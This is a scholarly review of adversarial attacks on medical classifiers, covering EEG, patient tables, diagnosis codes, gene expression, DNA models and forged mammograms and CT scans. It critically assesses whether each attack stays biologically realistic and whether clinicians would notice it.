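Doctors use the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to diagnose epilepsy. *Perturbing BEAMs* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that changes only the strength of four standard brain rhythms, between 0.5 and 30 hertz. In tests on 1,404 five-second recordings, the attack changed up to 80% of answers from networks that read maps of rhythm strength across the scalp. It changed at most 1% of answers from networks that read the raw signal, although a modified version reached 64%. The attack could still work when limited to natural rhythms, but its success depended heavily on the form in which the network received the data.

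Mohammadi and Zarei (2026), in *RobustSeiz*, limited only the size of the change, so their attack may produce signals that no brain could. Their study of four seizure detectors is more useful for comparing deliberate and accidental disturbances. On one hospital's recordings, an attack sized at 5% of each channel's typical variation lowered the largest detector's F1 score from 0.62 to 0.07. Random noise twice as large lowered no detector's score by more than 0.03. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the noise passed through each detector's filters and the attack did not. But simulated noise from a badly attached electrode, at 200 microvolts, did nearly as much damage as the attack and reduced the share of seizures that the largest detector found from 57% to 6%.

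## Do attacks survive biological limits? Vital signs, laboratory values and questionnaires

A heart tracing consists of thousands of voltages on a single scale, so an attacker can spread a small change over all of them. A row in a table of patient data has fewer values, and they differ in kind. It might hold a heart rate, a yes-or-no answer about diabetes and a type of hospital admission. Software usually turns a category into several columns, one per option, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. A gradient attack treats these columns like any others, so it may put 0.7 in the column for emergency admission, where only 0 or 1 is valid.

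In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an attack designed for images put values as high as 247,739 into a column meant for category codes, but a version adapted to tables did not.

Other columns, such as age, can't change at all, and some must change together. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, give the example of body mass index (BMI), which depends on height and weight. They point out that many links are less clear-cut, and that some involve values the attacker can't see.

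### Four ways to obey a rule

Suppose a patient is 1.75 metres tall and weighs 80 kilograms, which gives a BMI of 26.1. An attacker wants the model's input to describe a heavier patient. An ordinary gradient step raises the weight to 82 kilograms and the BMI to 28.1, but a person who is 1.75 metres tall and weighs 82 kilograms has a BMI of 26.8.

**Projection** is simple for ranges because the attack only has to clip the value, as in ordinary projected gradient descent. For fixed attributes, an attack can set the gradient to zero so the value never changes, as *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) does. Finding the nearest valid record is much harder when a rule links several columns.

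**Penalties** subtract the mismatch, here 1.3, from the quantity the attack maximises, without correcting the record. This trades off fooling the model against obeying the rule, so the resulting record may still break the rule slightly.

**Repair** recalculates the BMI as 26.8, which reverses two thirds of the attack's change to that column. Repairing after every step is less likely to undo the attack than repairing once at the end, as with smoothing in attacks on heart tracings. Where no formula exists, Itzhakev and colleagues train regression models to predict the dependent value from the others. This could keep haematocrit consistent with haemoglobin, for example, although real patients vary around the prediction.

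**Search** methods need no gradient. The best-known, MOEVA, varies and recombines many candidate records and keeps those that do best at obeying the rules, fooling the model and staying close to the original. It is slower than gradient methods but also works on models that have no useful gradient, such as random forests.

### CAPGD and CAA on intensive-care records

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* combines these approaches in two algorithms. The first, CAPGD, adapts projected gradient descent. Its loss includes the penalties:

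L′(x) = L(x) − Σ penalty(x, ω)

Here L(x) is the model's ordinary loss, and the sum runs over all rules ω. The basic step is

x ← R( P( x + η · ∇L′(x) ) )

where η is the step size, P brings the record back within the perturbation budget, and R repairs every value that an equation defines. CAPGD starts with a step of twice the budget and halves it when the loss stops rising reliably. Each new step also keeps a quarter of the previous movement, which helps the attack to continue in a useful direction. The program runs once from the original record and once from a random record nearby, in case every route from the original leads to invalid records.

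The second algorithm, CAA, runs CAPGD first, then runs MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD failed. An attack counts as successful only if the final record obeys every rule, stays within the budget and receives the wrong label.

One of the four test datasets, WiDS, describes 91,713 intensive-care patients with 186 values each. The researchers wrote 30 rules for it and trained five neural networks to predict whether a patient would survive. They attacked only the records of patients who had died and whose deaths the network had predicted. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the patients who died. CPGD is an older gradient attack that also uses penalties.

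| Network | Unaltered | CPGD | CAPGD | CAA | Correct predictions CAA overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 75.5 | 75.2 | 48.0 | 45.9 | 39% |
| RLN | 77.5 | 77.3 | 61.8 | 60.9 | 21% |
| VIME | 72.3 | 71.5 | 51.4 | 50.3 | 30% |
| STG | 77.6 | 77.5 | 65.1 | 63.8 | 18% |
| TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 5.3 | 93% |

Tested only with CPGD, these networks would have seemed almost immune. Every column used the same rules and budget, so the difference comes entirely from the attack. Even CAPGD can give the same false impression. On a network-traffic dataset with 360 rules, it never succeeded, but MOEVA fooled TabNet on every record the network had classified correctly.

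The budget limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered records to 0.5. If every value runs from 0 to 1, the attacker can move one value by half its range, or all 186 by about 4% each. With ten times that budget, accuracy fell to between 2% and 8% on all five networks. So for nearly every patient, there is a record that obeys all 30 rules and that the network classifies as a survivor's. But a change that large can replace a dying patient's results with a healthy person's, which would be a forged finding. TabNet's result is more worrying, because its accuracy fell to 29% with only half the original budget.

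All 30 rules are linear. A linear rule can require that the day's lowest heart rate not exceed the highest, but it can't express the formula for BMI (weight divided by height squared) or the blood-gas equation. A record could therefore pass all 30 and still be impossible. The rules also seem to contain few equations, since removing the repair step made almost no difference on this dataset. These results show that attacks survive a modest set of biological rules, and a fuller set might stop more.

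### Coded patient histories

While Sun and colleagues altered vital signs and laboratory values, other researchers have attacked histories made up of diagnosis codes. Each visit has a list of codes, and the smallest possible change is to add, remove or replace one.

*Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019) introduced LAVA, an attack that uses knowledge of the model to find the codes that most affect its prediction and changes as few of them as possible. It reduced the model's AUPR from 0.5 to 0.08. AUPR combines the share of sick patients the model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Random guessing scores roughly the share of patients who have the disease, so 0.08 could still be better than guessing if the disease is rare.

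In *MedAttacker*, Ye, Luo and colleagues (2021) assumed that the attacker sees only the model's risk scores. They used insurance claims to attack three models that predict heart failure, kidney disease or dementia. The attacker had access to at most 20 visits and could replace at most five codes, each with another from the same diagnostic category. Patients averaged about 40 visits, with four or five codes per visit, so five codes are about 3% of a typical history.

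MedAttacker succeeded on an average of 11.83% of patients for heart failure, 14.55% for kidney disease and 15.30% for dementia across the three models. Results for single models ranged from 3.46% to 26.83%. Five random replacements succeeded on about 1%. These are shares of the whole test set, including patients whose outcome the model had predicted wrongly before the attack, so the rates among correctly predicted patients must be higher. Ye and colleagues also ran LAVA against one of the models, where it succeeded on 10.85% to 12.34% of patients, compared with 8.84% to 14.68% for MedAttacker.

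In one example, replacing three diagnosis codes lowered a patient's predicted risk of heart failure from 0.70 to 0.33. The attack changed low back pain to a neck disorder, chronic airway obstruction to a form of chronic bronchitis, and alcohol abuse to alcohol dependence in remission. Each replacement is close in meaning to the original, so this is fairly good evidence of a fault in the model. But the attack changed the alcohol code only at the second visit and left the original at the third and fourth, so the altered history shows a remission followed by renewed abuse. That can happen, but a rule about categories doesn't ensure that one visit fits with the next.

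*SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) used stricter rules but also allowed the attacker to add and remove codes. Two codes in the same category may exclude each other, such as an open and a closed fracture of the same bone, so the attack adds or substitutes only codes that often occur with the original one in real records. A separate network must also rate the altered history as at least 0.90 similar to the original, where 1 is identical.

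One study tested models that rank patients by how soon they will develop acute kidney injury. One model, DeepSurv, put 69% of comparable pairs of patients in the right order before the attack and 6% afterwards. This attack is close to a worst case, because the attacker alters every patient's history and knows who will develop the injury and when. When the test included only patients who did develop it, the share fell from 55% to 41%.

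The attack most often added the code for a heart attack, in 12.4% of cases. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues cite evidence that a heart attack raises the risk of acute kidney injury 2.6-fold, so a good model should respond to that code. These changes passed the similarity test even though a doctor would hardly call the original and altered histories equivalent. Much of this attack's success may therefore come from forged findings.

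### 247 rules for a questionnaire

Liu makes the strongest claim that attacks still work when medical rules limit them. The target is a program that chooses up to eight health questions to ask each person, then predicts whether that person will die within four years. Liu trained and tested it on 182,630 records from a US health survey, with 50 possible inputs. Liu then used six white-box attacks, each with seven budgets, to try to reverse the predictions for 1,000 people whom the program had classified correctly. The average success rate ranged from 33.08% for the fast gradient sign method to 64.70% for AutoAttack, which combines several methods.

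These averages depend heavily on the budgets chosen. Liu scaled every input to run from −1 to 1 and used budgets from 0.1 to 2.0. A budget of 2.0 covers the whole scale, so the attacker can replace any answer with any other. Attack success ranged from 18.36% to 36.52% at the smallest budget and from 57.35% to 91.09% at the largest. Liu concedes that clinicians would probably notice the largest changes but includes them in the averages.

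Even a moderate budget can make a record describe a different person. A budget of 0.3 allows a change in age from 45 to 55, which Liu describes as realistic ageing or measurement uncertainty. But age is a fixed attribute, and a 55-year-old is more likely to die within four years than a 45-year-old, so a program that raises its estimate of that risk has responded correctly to a false record.

Unless the program rounded the answers, some of the success at small budgets probably comes from impossible questionnaires. Most of the 50 inputs are yes-or-no answers or single options from a list, and on this scale turning a "no" into a "yes" takes a change of 2.0. A change of 0.1 produces an answer that nobody could give. Four of the inputs are separate options for the same question about general health, so at most one of them can apply. The rules that Liu describes don't forbid fractional answers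 or two options at once.

Several of the rules cover variables that aren't among the 50 inputs. These include blood pressure and glucose, so the overly strict rules about them can't have affected the results. Liu also gives a rise in systolic pressure from 120 to 144 as an example of a plausible change, although 144 exceeds the paper's own limit of 140 for anyone under 60.

Other rules could have affected the results, and some are wrong. One allows chronic obstructive pulmonary disease only in people who have smoked or had harmful exposure at work, but air pollution and an inherited protein deficiency can also cause it. When an attack lowered the BMI of a 25-year-old from 35 to 18, Liu's program raised it to 22.5, supposedly the lowest healthy value for young adults. The usual lower limit is 18.5, so this correction treats many healthy people's BMIs as implausible.

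Liu's figure of 97.6% for clinically plausible records is the share of combinations of attack and budget (41 of 42) that passed an initial check of value ranges, not the share of altered records that were plausible. Only 35 of the 42 combinations passed the check of correlations.

The paper gives no success rates for attacks made without the rules, so it doesn't show how much the rules limited the attacks. The white-box attacks by Finlayson and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% on all three kinds of image, but Liu attributes success rates of 15% to 25% to that work and concludes from the comparison that models of tabular data are more vulnerable than image models. The questionnaire program may well be easy to fool, but Liu's paper is weak evidence that biologically valid attacks can fool it.

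### Testing the rules before the model

Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that incomplete or poorly specified rules can let invalid records through or restrict the attacker too much. The first error inflates the attack's success rate and the second lowers it. A researcher unsure of the rules could run the attack twice, once under strict rules that accept only believable records and once under loose rules that accept every believable record, even if some others get through, and report both success rates. The true rate should lie between them, provided the attack is close to the best possible in each case.

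The rules should be tested on real patient records before they are applied to any attack. A rule is too strict if it rejects many genuine records that its authors haven't seen. *EHR2Path* (2025), which tests computer-generated patient histories rather than attacks, shows how to do this. It flags any value outside the range that covers the middle 98% of real results, and any jump between successive measurements larger than 99% of real ones. It also checks that systolic pressure is at least as high as diastolic. It then applies the same checks to real histories for comparison.

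That comparison is essential, because a range covering 98% of results excludes 2% of real ones by design. With ten independent values per patient, such ranges would flag about 18% of real patients. The blood-pressure rule should hold for every real patient but is too loose, since it would also accept a reading of 200 over 10. Researchers could measure this looseness by inserting known errors into real records, such as one patient's bicarbonate in another patient's blood-gas result, and counting how many the rules catch.

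Each rule must also work on a single record, which Liu's limit on correlation coefficients can't do. Applying the limit to a large group doesn't help much, because one altered record barely changes the correlation. Suppose haemoglobin and haematocrit have a correlation of 0.90 in 1,000 patients. If an attacker takes an average patient and raises one value by three standard deviations and lowers the other by three, the correlation falls only to 0.88.

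He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, use a test that would catch this record. They call a record an outlier if its Mahalanobis distance from the rest of the data exceeds

t = √( χ²(α, d) )

Here d is the number of values, α is the share of normal records that the test may wrongly flag, and χ² is the corresponding cut-off of the chi-squared distribution. With two values and α = 5%, t is about 2.4, while the altered patient's distance from the average is about 13. The cut-off relies on the values roughly following a bell curve. Many laboratory results do not, so it too needs checking against real patients.

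TabAttackBench reports this outlier rate for five attacks on 11 datasets, along with the number of values changed and the size of the changes. Itzhakev and colleagues propose a stricter comparison, in which the altered record must look normal for the class the model now assigns it. For example, if an attack changes a prediction from death to survival, the record should resemble those of real survivors. This comparison catches records that look normal only for the original class, but a skilfully forged finding would pass easily.

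Measures of validity can also mislead. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) reports the total size of rule violations alongside the model's accuracy under attack. Its method fooled the model about as often as ordinary projected gradient descent, and its violations totalled about a tenth of those left by the next-best attack. A small total is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many records obey every rule.

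How a study treats invalid records can greatly change its result. Suppose an attack alters 100 correctly classified records, 40 of the altered records obey the rules, and 30 of those fool the model. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* would count 30 successes in 100, or 30%. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) calculates accuracy only on records that obey the rules, which here would mean 30 successes in 40, or 75%. Its program derives the rules from the data, so any error in them also changes the denominator.

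TabAttackBench has a different problem with its denominator, because its formula counts every wrong answer as a success. One of its models is right on only 64% of unaltered records, so an attack that changes nothing would have a 36% success rate. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial models, measures how such choices in the test procedure change conclusions about robustness.

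## Do attacks survive biological limits? Gene expression and DNA sequences

A laboratory measures how active each gene is by counting the RNA copies that cells have made of it. The resulting gene-expression profile can describe a piece of tissue or, in single-cell sequencing, one cell. A variant classifier takes a difference between a patient's DNA or protein sequence and the usual one and predicts whether it is pathogenic (causes disease) or benign.

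Biological plausibility is hard to define for both kinds of data. Genes act in groups, but the links between them differ from tissue to tissue, and nobody has a complete list. Single-cell profiles also contain many zeros because sequencing misses much of the RNA in a cell, so a program that rejected every profile with an unexpected zero would reject most real cells.

Any string of the letters A, C, G and T describes a DNA molecule that could exist, so almost no altered sequence is physically impossible. But a tiny change can alter the correct answer. Sickle-cell disease, for instance, comes from one changed letter in a haemoglobin gene, so if an attack makes that change and the classifier switches from "benign" to "pathogenic", the classifier is right. People can look at an altered photograph and check that the correct answer has stayed the same (label preservation), but they can't do this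 with a DNA sequence. *Poisoning the Genome* (Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) calls the property that DNA lacks "semantic transparency".

### Mixing two gene-expression profiles

In *FIMBA*, Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi (2024) attacked classifiers for cancer and COVID-19. The cancer data covered 2,880 genes in each of 18,673 tissue samples. The COVID-19 data covered 2,000 genes in each of 50,000 single lung cells, taken from autopsies of 19 people who had died of the disease and seven who had not had it. The researchers trained three neural networks and two models built from decision trees (a random forest and XGBoost) on each dataset.

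The attack ranks genes by their SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributes to a model's answer. Calculating them takes only queries to the model, and ten samples were enough for a usable ranking. The attack then finds the most similar profile that the model misclassifies and moves the top-ranked genes towards that profile:

x′ = a + t · (b − a)

Here a is a gene's original value, b is its value in the other profile, and t is at least 8/9. The remaining genes keep their original values, so the result is close to a splice of two real profiles.

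Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi show the resulting accuracy only as curves, without exact values. Accuracy fell much faster after the attack had changed roughly 400 genes, which is 14% of the genes in the cancer data and 20% in the COVID-19 data. The tree-based models stopped losing accuracy at 500 to 600 changed genes on the cancer data and 800 to 1,250 on the COVID-19 data, while the neural networks kept getting worse. White-box gradient attacks cut the networks' accuracy on the cancer data to between 0.1% and 18.6%, but they could change each gene by up to a quarter of its range. Two existing black-box attacks left accuracy at 97% or more.

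Whether the original label still fits the altered profile depends on the profile the attack moves it towards. If the attack moves a tumour towards another tumour that the model misses, the result mixes two cancers and is probably still a cancer. But Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi also tested a version that moves samples towards correctly classified samples of the opposite class. This replaces a tumour's most informative genes with those of healthy tissue, and after several hundred genes it is hard to justify calling "healthy" the wrong label.

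To test whether the attack would escape notice, they treated the list of gene values as a signal, like a sound recording, and compared its frequency spectrum before and after the attack. On the cancer data the similarity was about 0.9, where 1 is identical, but for false negatives it fell as low as 0.35. The order of genes in a file is mostly a convention, so the spectrum can't show whether genes that normally rise together still do. Each altered value is plausible on its own because it lies close to a value from a real sample, but it is still unknown whether a patient could have 400 gene values from one profile and 2,480 from another.

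### Switching genes on and off

Other researchers have attacked classifiers that label cell types, such as B cells or monocytes. These labels are not diagnoses, but a laboratory might use them to look for diseased cells. Gradient attacks can't run on random forests, so *Adversarial training improves model interpretability in single-cell RNA-seq analysis* replaced a published random-forest classifier with another kind of model before attacking it. *adverSCarial* (Fievet, Broséus and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem with attacks that need only the classifier's output.

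Their simplest attack changes one gene's value in every cell of a cluster, a group of similar cells that the software labels together. The new value can be the 1st or 99th percentile of the gene's observed values, which imitates switching it off or on, or a value far beyond any in the data. The table shows how many successful single-gene attacks they found on nine types of blood cell.

| Classifier | Method | 1st or 99th percentile | Extreme outliers |
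|---|---|---|---|
| scType | Known marker genes | 185 | More than 1,500 |
| CHETAH | Stepwise comparison with reference cells | 2 | 4 |
| scAnnotatR | Support vector machine | 6 | 80 |
| scRF | Random forest | 0 | 0 |
| scMLP | Neural network | None reported | About 200,000 |

No cell produces the outlier values, so we can learn little from them about possible patients. Fievet and colleagues recommend a range check, which would remove them. The neural network's 200,000 failures mainly show a risk from corrupted files.

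In one attack that stayed within the observed range, switching on a single gene, ICAM1, made scType label naive B cells as endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. B cells produce ICAM1 when an infection activates them, so a B cell with this gene switched on is possible, and calling it an endothelial cell is a real error. The altered cluster as a whole is less believable, because the attack gives every cell the same ICAM1 value, whereas real single-cell values vary widely.

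Fievet and colleagues also looked for the opposite failure, in which the label should change but doesn't. They could set all but nine genes in the naive B cells to the 99th percentile without changing scType's label. No real cell expresses nearly all its genes at such high levels, so this result can't describe a patient, but it shows how few genes scType uses.

A third attack changes genes one at a time until the label switches. Its gentler setting moves each chosen gene's expression by half its value plus half a unit. Across four datasets, this setting required changing 10 to 28 genes for scAnnotatR and 151 to 2,121 for the neural network. The attack doesn't keep related genes consistent. The cell may well still be the same type after 20 genes are altered, but this isn't a safe assumption after 2,000.

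### Removing a cell's neighbours

Many programs label each cell and then correct the label using similar cells from the same sample. *CohortHijack* (Vashagh and Vashagh, August 2026) left the target cell untouched and deleted some of the other cells in its sample. Because this attack changes no expression values, it avoids the problem of keeping altered values plausible.

In the main experiments, the final score for each cell type was the average of the classifier's probability and the support from the 25 most similar cells. Suppose the classifier gives a cell a 45% probability of being type A rather than type B, and 15 of its 25 neighbours are clearly type A. The support is 60% and the average is 52.5%, so the program labels the cell A. If someone deletes two type-A neighbours and two type-B cells take their places, the support falls to 52% and the average to 48.5%, so the label changes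 to B.

Vashagh and Vashagh tested this on human blood cells and on Paul15, a collection of developing blood cells from mice. They targeted cells that the program had labelled correctly but with low confidence. On Paul15, their best search changed the labels of 24.33% of targets with one classifier and 19.67% with another. Successful attacks typically deleted 0.64% and 1.27% of the cells, respectively, and fewer than 0.4% of the other cells they checked changed label. When they turned off the correction step, no labels changed. The human blood cells, whose types are easier to tell apart, were more stable. Deleting 5% of them changed the labels of at most 5.67% of targets, although they didn't run the stronger search on these cells.

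They also tested CellTypist, an established annotation program that can label a cell independently or by a vote among the cells in its cluster. The target's independent label never changed in 840 tests, but its voted label did. Among 30 cells whose two labels initially disagreed, deleting the nearest 1% of cells changed the voted label in 46.67% of tests, compared with 26.67% for deleting a random 1%. Among 30 cells whose labels initially agreed, every method changed the voted label in between 3% and 10% of tests.

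Of the attacks on expression data, this one seems most likely to survive biological limits. Every remaining cell is a real measurement, so no check on individual profiles can reject it, and the target cell's correct label can't have changed. Laboratories also routinely discard low-quality cells, so a sample with 1% fewer cells looks normal. The CellTypist results support the measurement-error view at least as much as the security view, since random losses alone changed more than a quarter of the uncertain labels. But the attack only works on uncertain cells, and changing one cell's label is a much smaller effect than changing a patient's diagnosis.

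### Replacing letters of DNA

Genomic foundation models are large networks that learn patterns from DNA much as language models learn from text. In *GenoArmory*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2025) attacked five of them on 26 datasets. The models' tasks were to recognise promoters (stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene), chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA, and the places where regulatory proteins attach, rather than to make a diagnosis.

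| Attack | What it does | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| BertAttack | Replaces pieces of the sequence with ones a language model suggests | 99.00% |
| TextFooler | Replaces the most influential pieces with similar ones | 94.72% |
| Projected gradient descent | Takes small steps along the gradient | 39.09% |
| FIMBA | Moves influential inputs towards another sample | 37.10% |

Success here means the relative drop in accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 0.8% counts as 99%.

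BertAttack and TextFooler were developed for ordinary text, where replacing "film" with "movie" keeps the meaning of a review, but replacing one piece of DNA with another may change what the sequence does. Luo and colleagues define an adversarial sequence by its distance from the original, and a small distance doesn't ensure that a promoter still works. They also report that attacks often hit biologically important regions, and take this as evidence that the models have learned meaningful features. That is reasonable, but changes in those regions also make the success rates less convincing. Many promoters contain a TATA box, a short sequence that helps the cell find where to start reading a gene. If an attack destroys the TATA box and the model stops calling the sequence a promoter, the model may be right. An unknown share of the 99% could therefore be correct classifications of sequences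 whose function had changed.

Projected gradient descent can't change DNA letters directly, because there are no values between an A and a C. It has to change the numbers that represent the letters inside the model. Unless a program converts those numbers back into letters, the attack doesn't produce an altered DNA sequence.

Yoo, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness in Classification tasks using DNA Language Models*, checked what their attacks did to the sequences. For one task, predicting which drugs a bacterial gene gives resistance to, they ran the altered genes through BLAST, a standard tool that searches databases for similar sequences. When the attack could change 10% of a gene's letters, BLAST still matched 93.05% of the genes to the original species. This fell to 16.25% at 30% and to 0.50% at 50%. The researchers acknowledge that such changes may alter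 a gene's biological meaning. The most damaging attacks were those that changed single letters.

The back-translation attack is much more likely to preserve the label. Cells read genes three letters at a time, and each triplet, called a codon, specifies one amino acid of a protein. Several codons can specify the same amino acid, so an attacker can translate a gene into its protein and then back into different DNA that encodes the same protein. Resistance usually depends on the protein, so the rewritten gene should still give resistance to the same drugs. The attack clearly reduced DNABERT2's accuracy, but two other models stayed fairly accurate.

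However, BLAST matched under 4% of the rewritten genes to the original species. A gene can therefore keep its label and still be unlikely to appear in any patient's infection. Yoo and colleagues also used back-translation on promoters, where it makes little biological sense because promoters mostly don't encode protein.

Simulated sequencing-machine errors reduced one model's accuracy on promoters from 88.92% to 86.08%. The drop is modest and comes from a single run, but unlike the deliberate attacks, such errors happen to real samples.

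The attack in *Enhancing Genomic Foundation Model Robustness through Iterative Black-Box Adversarial Training* (2025) follows stricter rules. It changes only two or three letters in a 300-letter promoter sequence, keeps the overall share of G and C balanced, preserves known functional patterns and favours the kinds of mutation that are common in nature. These rules make the original label much more likely to remain correct, though only a laboratory experiment could confirm that the altered promoter still works.

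### Changing the numbers inside a variant classifier

The study closest to a clinical decision is also the furthest from a possible patient sample. Zhan and Moore (2025), in *SafeGenes*, tested classifiers for variants linked to two groups of inherited heart disease, arrhythmias and cardiomyopathies (diseases of the heart muscle). The classifiers use protein language models, which estimate how likely each amino acid is at each position. The score is

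λ = | PLL(usual protein) − PLL(variant protein) |

where PLL adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over the whole protein. A large λ means that the variant makes the protein look much less natural. The classifier converts λ into a probability of disease, 2σ(λ) − 1, which reaches 50% when λ is about 1.1.

Zhan and Moore applied the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.01 to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent amino acids inside the model. For arrhythmia variants, the AUC fell only from 0.80 to 0.78. For cardiomyopathy variants, it fell from 0.80 to 0.62 in one analysis and from 0.78 to 0.73 in another, so the size of this drop is uncertain.

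They also placed ten artificial embeddings, called a soft prompt, in front of every protein and tuned them to make benign variants look pathogenic. This reduced the AUC by up to 10 percentage points in the smaller models. Most benign variants moved only a little, but some gained more than 1.0 in λ, enough to raise a probability of 5% to about 50%. This would not be an evasion attack if the tuning also changed the model's own weights, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it did.

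Neither method changes an amino acid. Each of the 20 standard amino acids has its own embedding, and an embedding shifted by 0.01 in every number generally matches none of them. An attacker couldn't produce that shift by tampering with a blood sample or a sequencing file, and would need to interfere with the software while it runs. The experiments show that the models are sensitive to changes in their internal numbers, but they don't set an upper limit on how much changing a real sequence could affect the models, because swapping one amino acid for another probably moves the embedding much further than 0.01.

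Testing these classifiers on protein sequences that a patient could have is difficult because any change to the protein creates a different variant, with its own correct label. Rewriting the DNA with equivalent codons wouldn't help an attacker, since the protein, and therefore the model's input, would stay the same. A tester could add a common, harmless variant elsewhere in the same protein and check whether the classifier's label for the original variant changes. Many patients carry such combinations, but a geneticist would still have to confirm that the two variants don't affect each other.

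## Would a clinician notice an altered result?

Human review can protect a patient even if nobody notices the attack. A perturbation too small to see leaves the signs of disease unchanged, so a clinician who reads the result without the classifier should still reach the right diagnosis. Visible noise may obscure some signs, but it also gives the clinician a reason to repeat the test, whereas a forged finding misleads even a careful clinician.

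### Invisible changes and visible noise

The evidence on invisible changes is fairly reassuring. Doctors who read altered heart tracings, for example, nearly always gave them the same class as the originals. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, argue that experts may easily catch such attacks, because the software's answer doesn't match what the image shows. But software also makes ordinary mistakes, so a radiologist couldn't conclude from a mismatch that someone had tampered with the image. The patient is safe as long as the radiologist overrules the software, whatever caused the error.

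Some published attacks are easy to see. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023) describes a study of retinal photographs in which both attacks were "detectable at first glance". On chest X-rays, Pal and colleagues found that the fast gradient sign method left conspicuous grain over the whole image, while projected gradient descent left fainter patterns, mainly in the lungs and the centre of the chest. A clinician can usually interpret the image despite such grain or ask for another one. The main danger is that the grain hides something small, such as the specks of calcium that may be the only sign of an early breast cancer. Unaltered medical images are often noisy too, so the clinician may assume the equipment caused the grain.

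A clinician sees a laboratory value only as a number, so changing it enough to matter usually amounts to forging a finding. The best protection is a second blood sample. Doctors often ask for one when a potassium result is unexpectedly high, because damaged blood cells can also cause a high reading.

### How realism can produce a forgery

Requiring an attack to be biologically realistic can force the attacker to forge a visible sign of disease instead of making an invisible change. Suppose a classifier reports fluid around the lung when its score is above zero, and a healthy patient scores −2. An attacker who can change pixels freely may gain the 2 points from a faint texture that no radiologist would see. If unnatural textures are forbidden, the attacker may gain only 0.5 points that way and have to get the other 1.5 by drawing what fluid looks like on an X-ray. A radiologist might then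 see fluid too, in which case the classifier has correctly classified a falsified image. SCAR's perturbation could be an example, since it may imitate the ST elevation of a heart attack.

Realism doesn't always have this effect. X-rays also differ in ways unrelated to disease, such as exposure and posture. If a classifier relies on those differences, a realistic attack can exploit them and still expose a genuine error.

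Clinicians have to diagnose the altered images to tell an error from a forgery. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) sets a strict standard for this. It tests for the opposite fault, in which a model keeps reporting a lesion that is no longer in the image, so it first has to establish that the lesion is gone. Specialists read 212 images one at a time, without knowing which are unedited, erasures or control edits. Each of the two editing tools produced 36 of the erasures. A tool fails if most readers still see a lesion in even one of its 36.

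### Forged mammograms

Zhou and colleagues trained one image generator to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and another to remove it from mammograms of cancer patients. Their classifier, trained on mammograms from the same group of 1,284 women, had an AUC of 0.82 on real test images. The alterations reversed the classifier's answer on 42 of the 44 images with cancer and 209 of the 319 without cancer that it had originally classified correctly, or 69.1% overall.

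In these apparent failures, the classifier was mostly labelling the images as the forgers intended. When Zhou and colleagues relabelled the images to match the forgeries, so that a mammogram with inserted cancer counted as positive, the AUC was 0.94. The classifier separated forged cancers from forged normal images better than it separated real cancers from real normal images, possibly because the generators exaggerated the patterns it relies on.

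Five breast radiologists then judged whether each of 436 mammograms, half of which were forgeries, was real. As training, they studied 100 forgeries beside the originals, with a third image showing the differences. They then judged another 440 mammograms.

| Experience | Forgeries recognised before training | After training | Real images recognised before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
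| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training helped the more experienced readers, but only the radiologist with 12 years' experience clearly improved. The one with 13 years recognised more forgeries but also rejected half of the real mammograms.

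Even the best result would be of little use in a clinic. After training, the radiologist with seven years' experience recognised 70% of the forgeries and wrongly rejected 5% of the real images. If one mammogram in 10,000 were forged, this radiologist would raise about 700 false alarms for every forgery caught.

The radiologists did not diagnose the images, so the study doesn't show how many forgeries would have led to a wrong diagnosis. They also saw the images at reduced resolution. In a clinic they would have sharper images and could compare them with the patient's earlier mammograms.

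### Cancers added to and removed from CT scans

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) used an image generator to add lung tumours to healthy scans and to remove them from the scans of patients who had them. They asked three radiologists, with two, five and seven years' experience, to diagnose 80 complete scans. The radiologists did not know that the study involved tampering. Thirty scans had added tumours, 30 had tumours removed and 20 were untouched. Half of the untouched scans were from patients with cancer.

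The average success rate was 99.2% for added cancers and 95.8% for removed ones. Mirsky and colleagues give 99% and 94% for the radiologists alone, so these averages seem to include a cancer-screening program they also tested. The radiologists read untouched scans accurately, missing only one cancer in 30 readings of scans with cancer and raising no false alarms on the healthy scans. They thought a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Only one radiologist reported anything odd, which was some noise where a tumour had been.

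Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to look for forgeries in 20 more scans. The attack's success rate fell to 70% for added cancers but only to 90% for removed ones (60% and 87% for the radiologists alone). With only five scans of each kind, these figures are rough. Still, it makes sense that a warning helps less with removed cancers, because a radiologist can examine a suspicious tumour but has little to go on when one is missing.

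Cruder forgeries were easy to spot. When a simple program pasted real tumours into ten healthy scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten as fakes, but also mistook three of ten genuine scans for fakes.

### Newer image generators

In August 2026, Pal and colleagues attacked a chest X-ray classifier by altering images with a text-guided image generator. They checked the results with a clinician, whose reading usually stayed the same, so most of the successful attacks seem to have exposed errors by the classifier.

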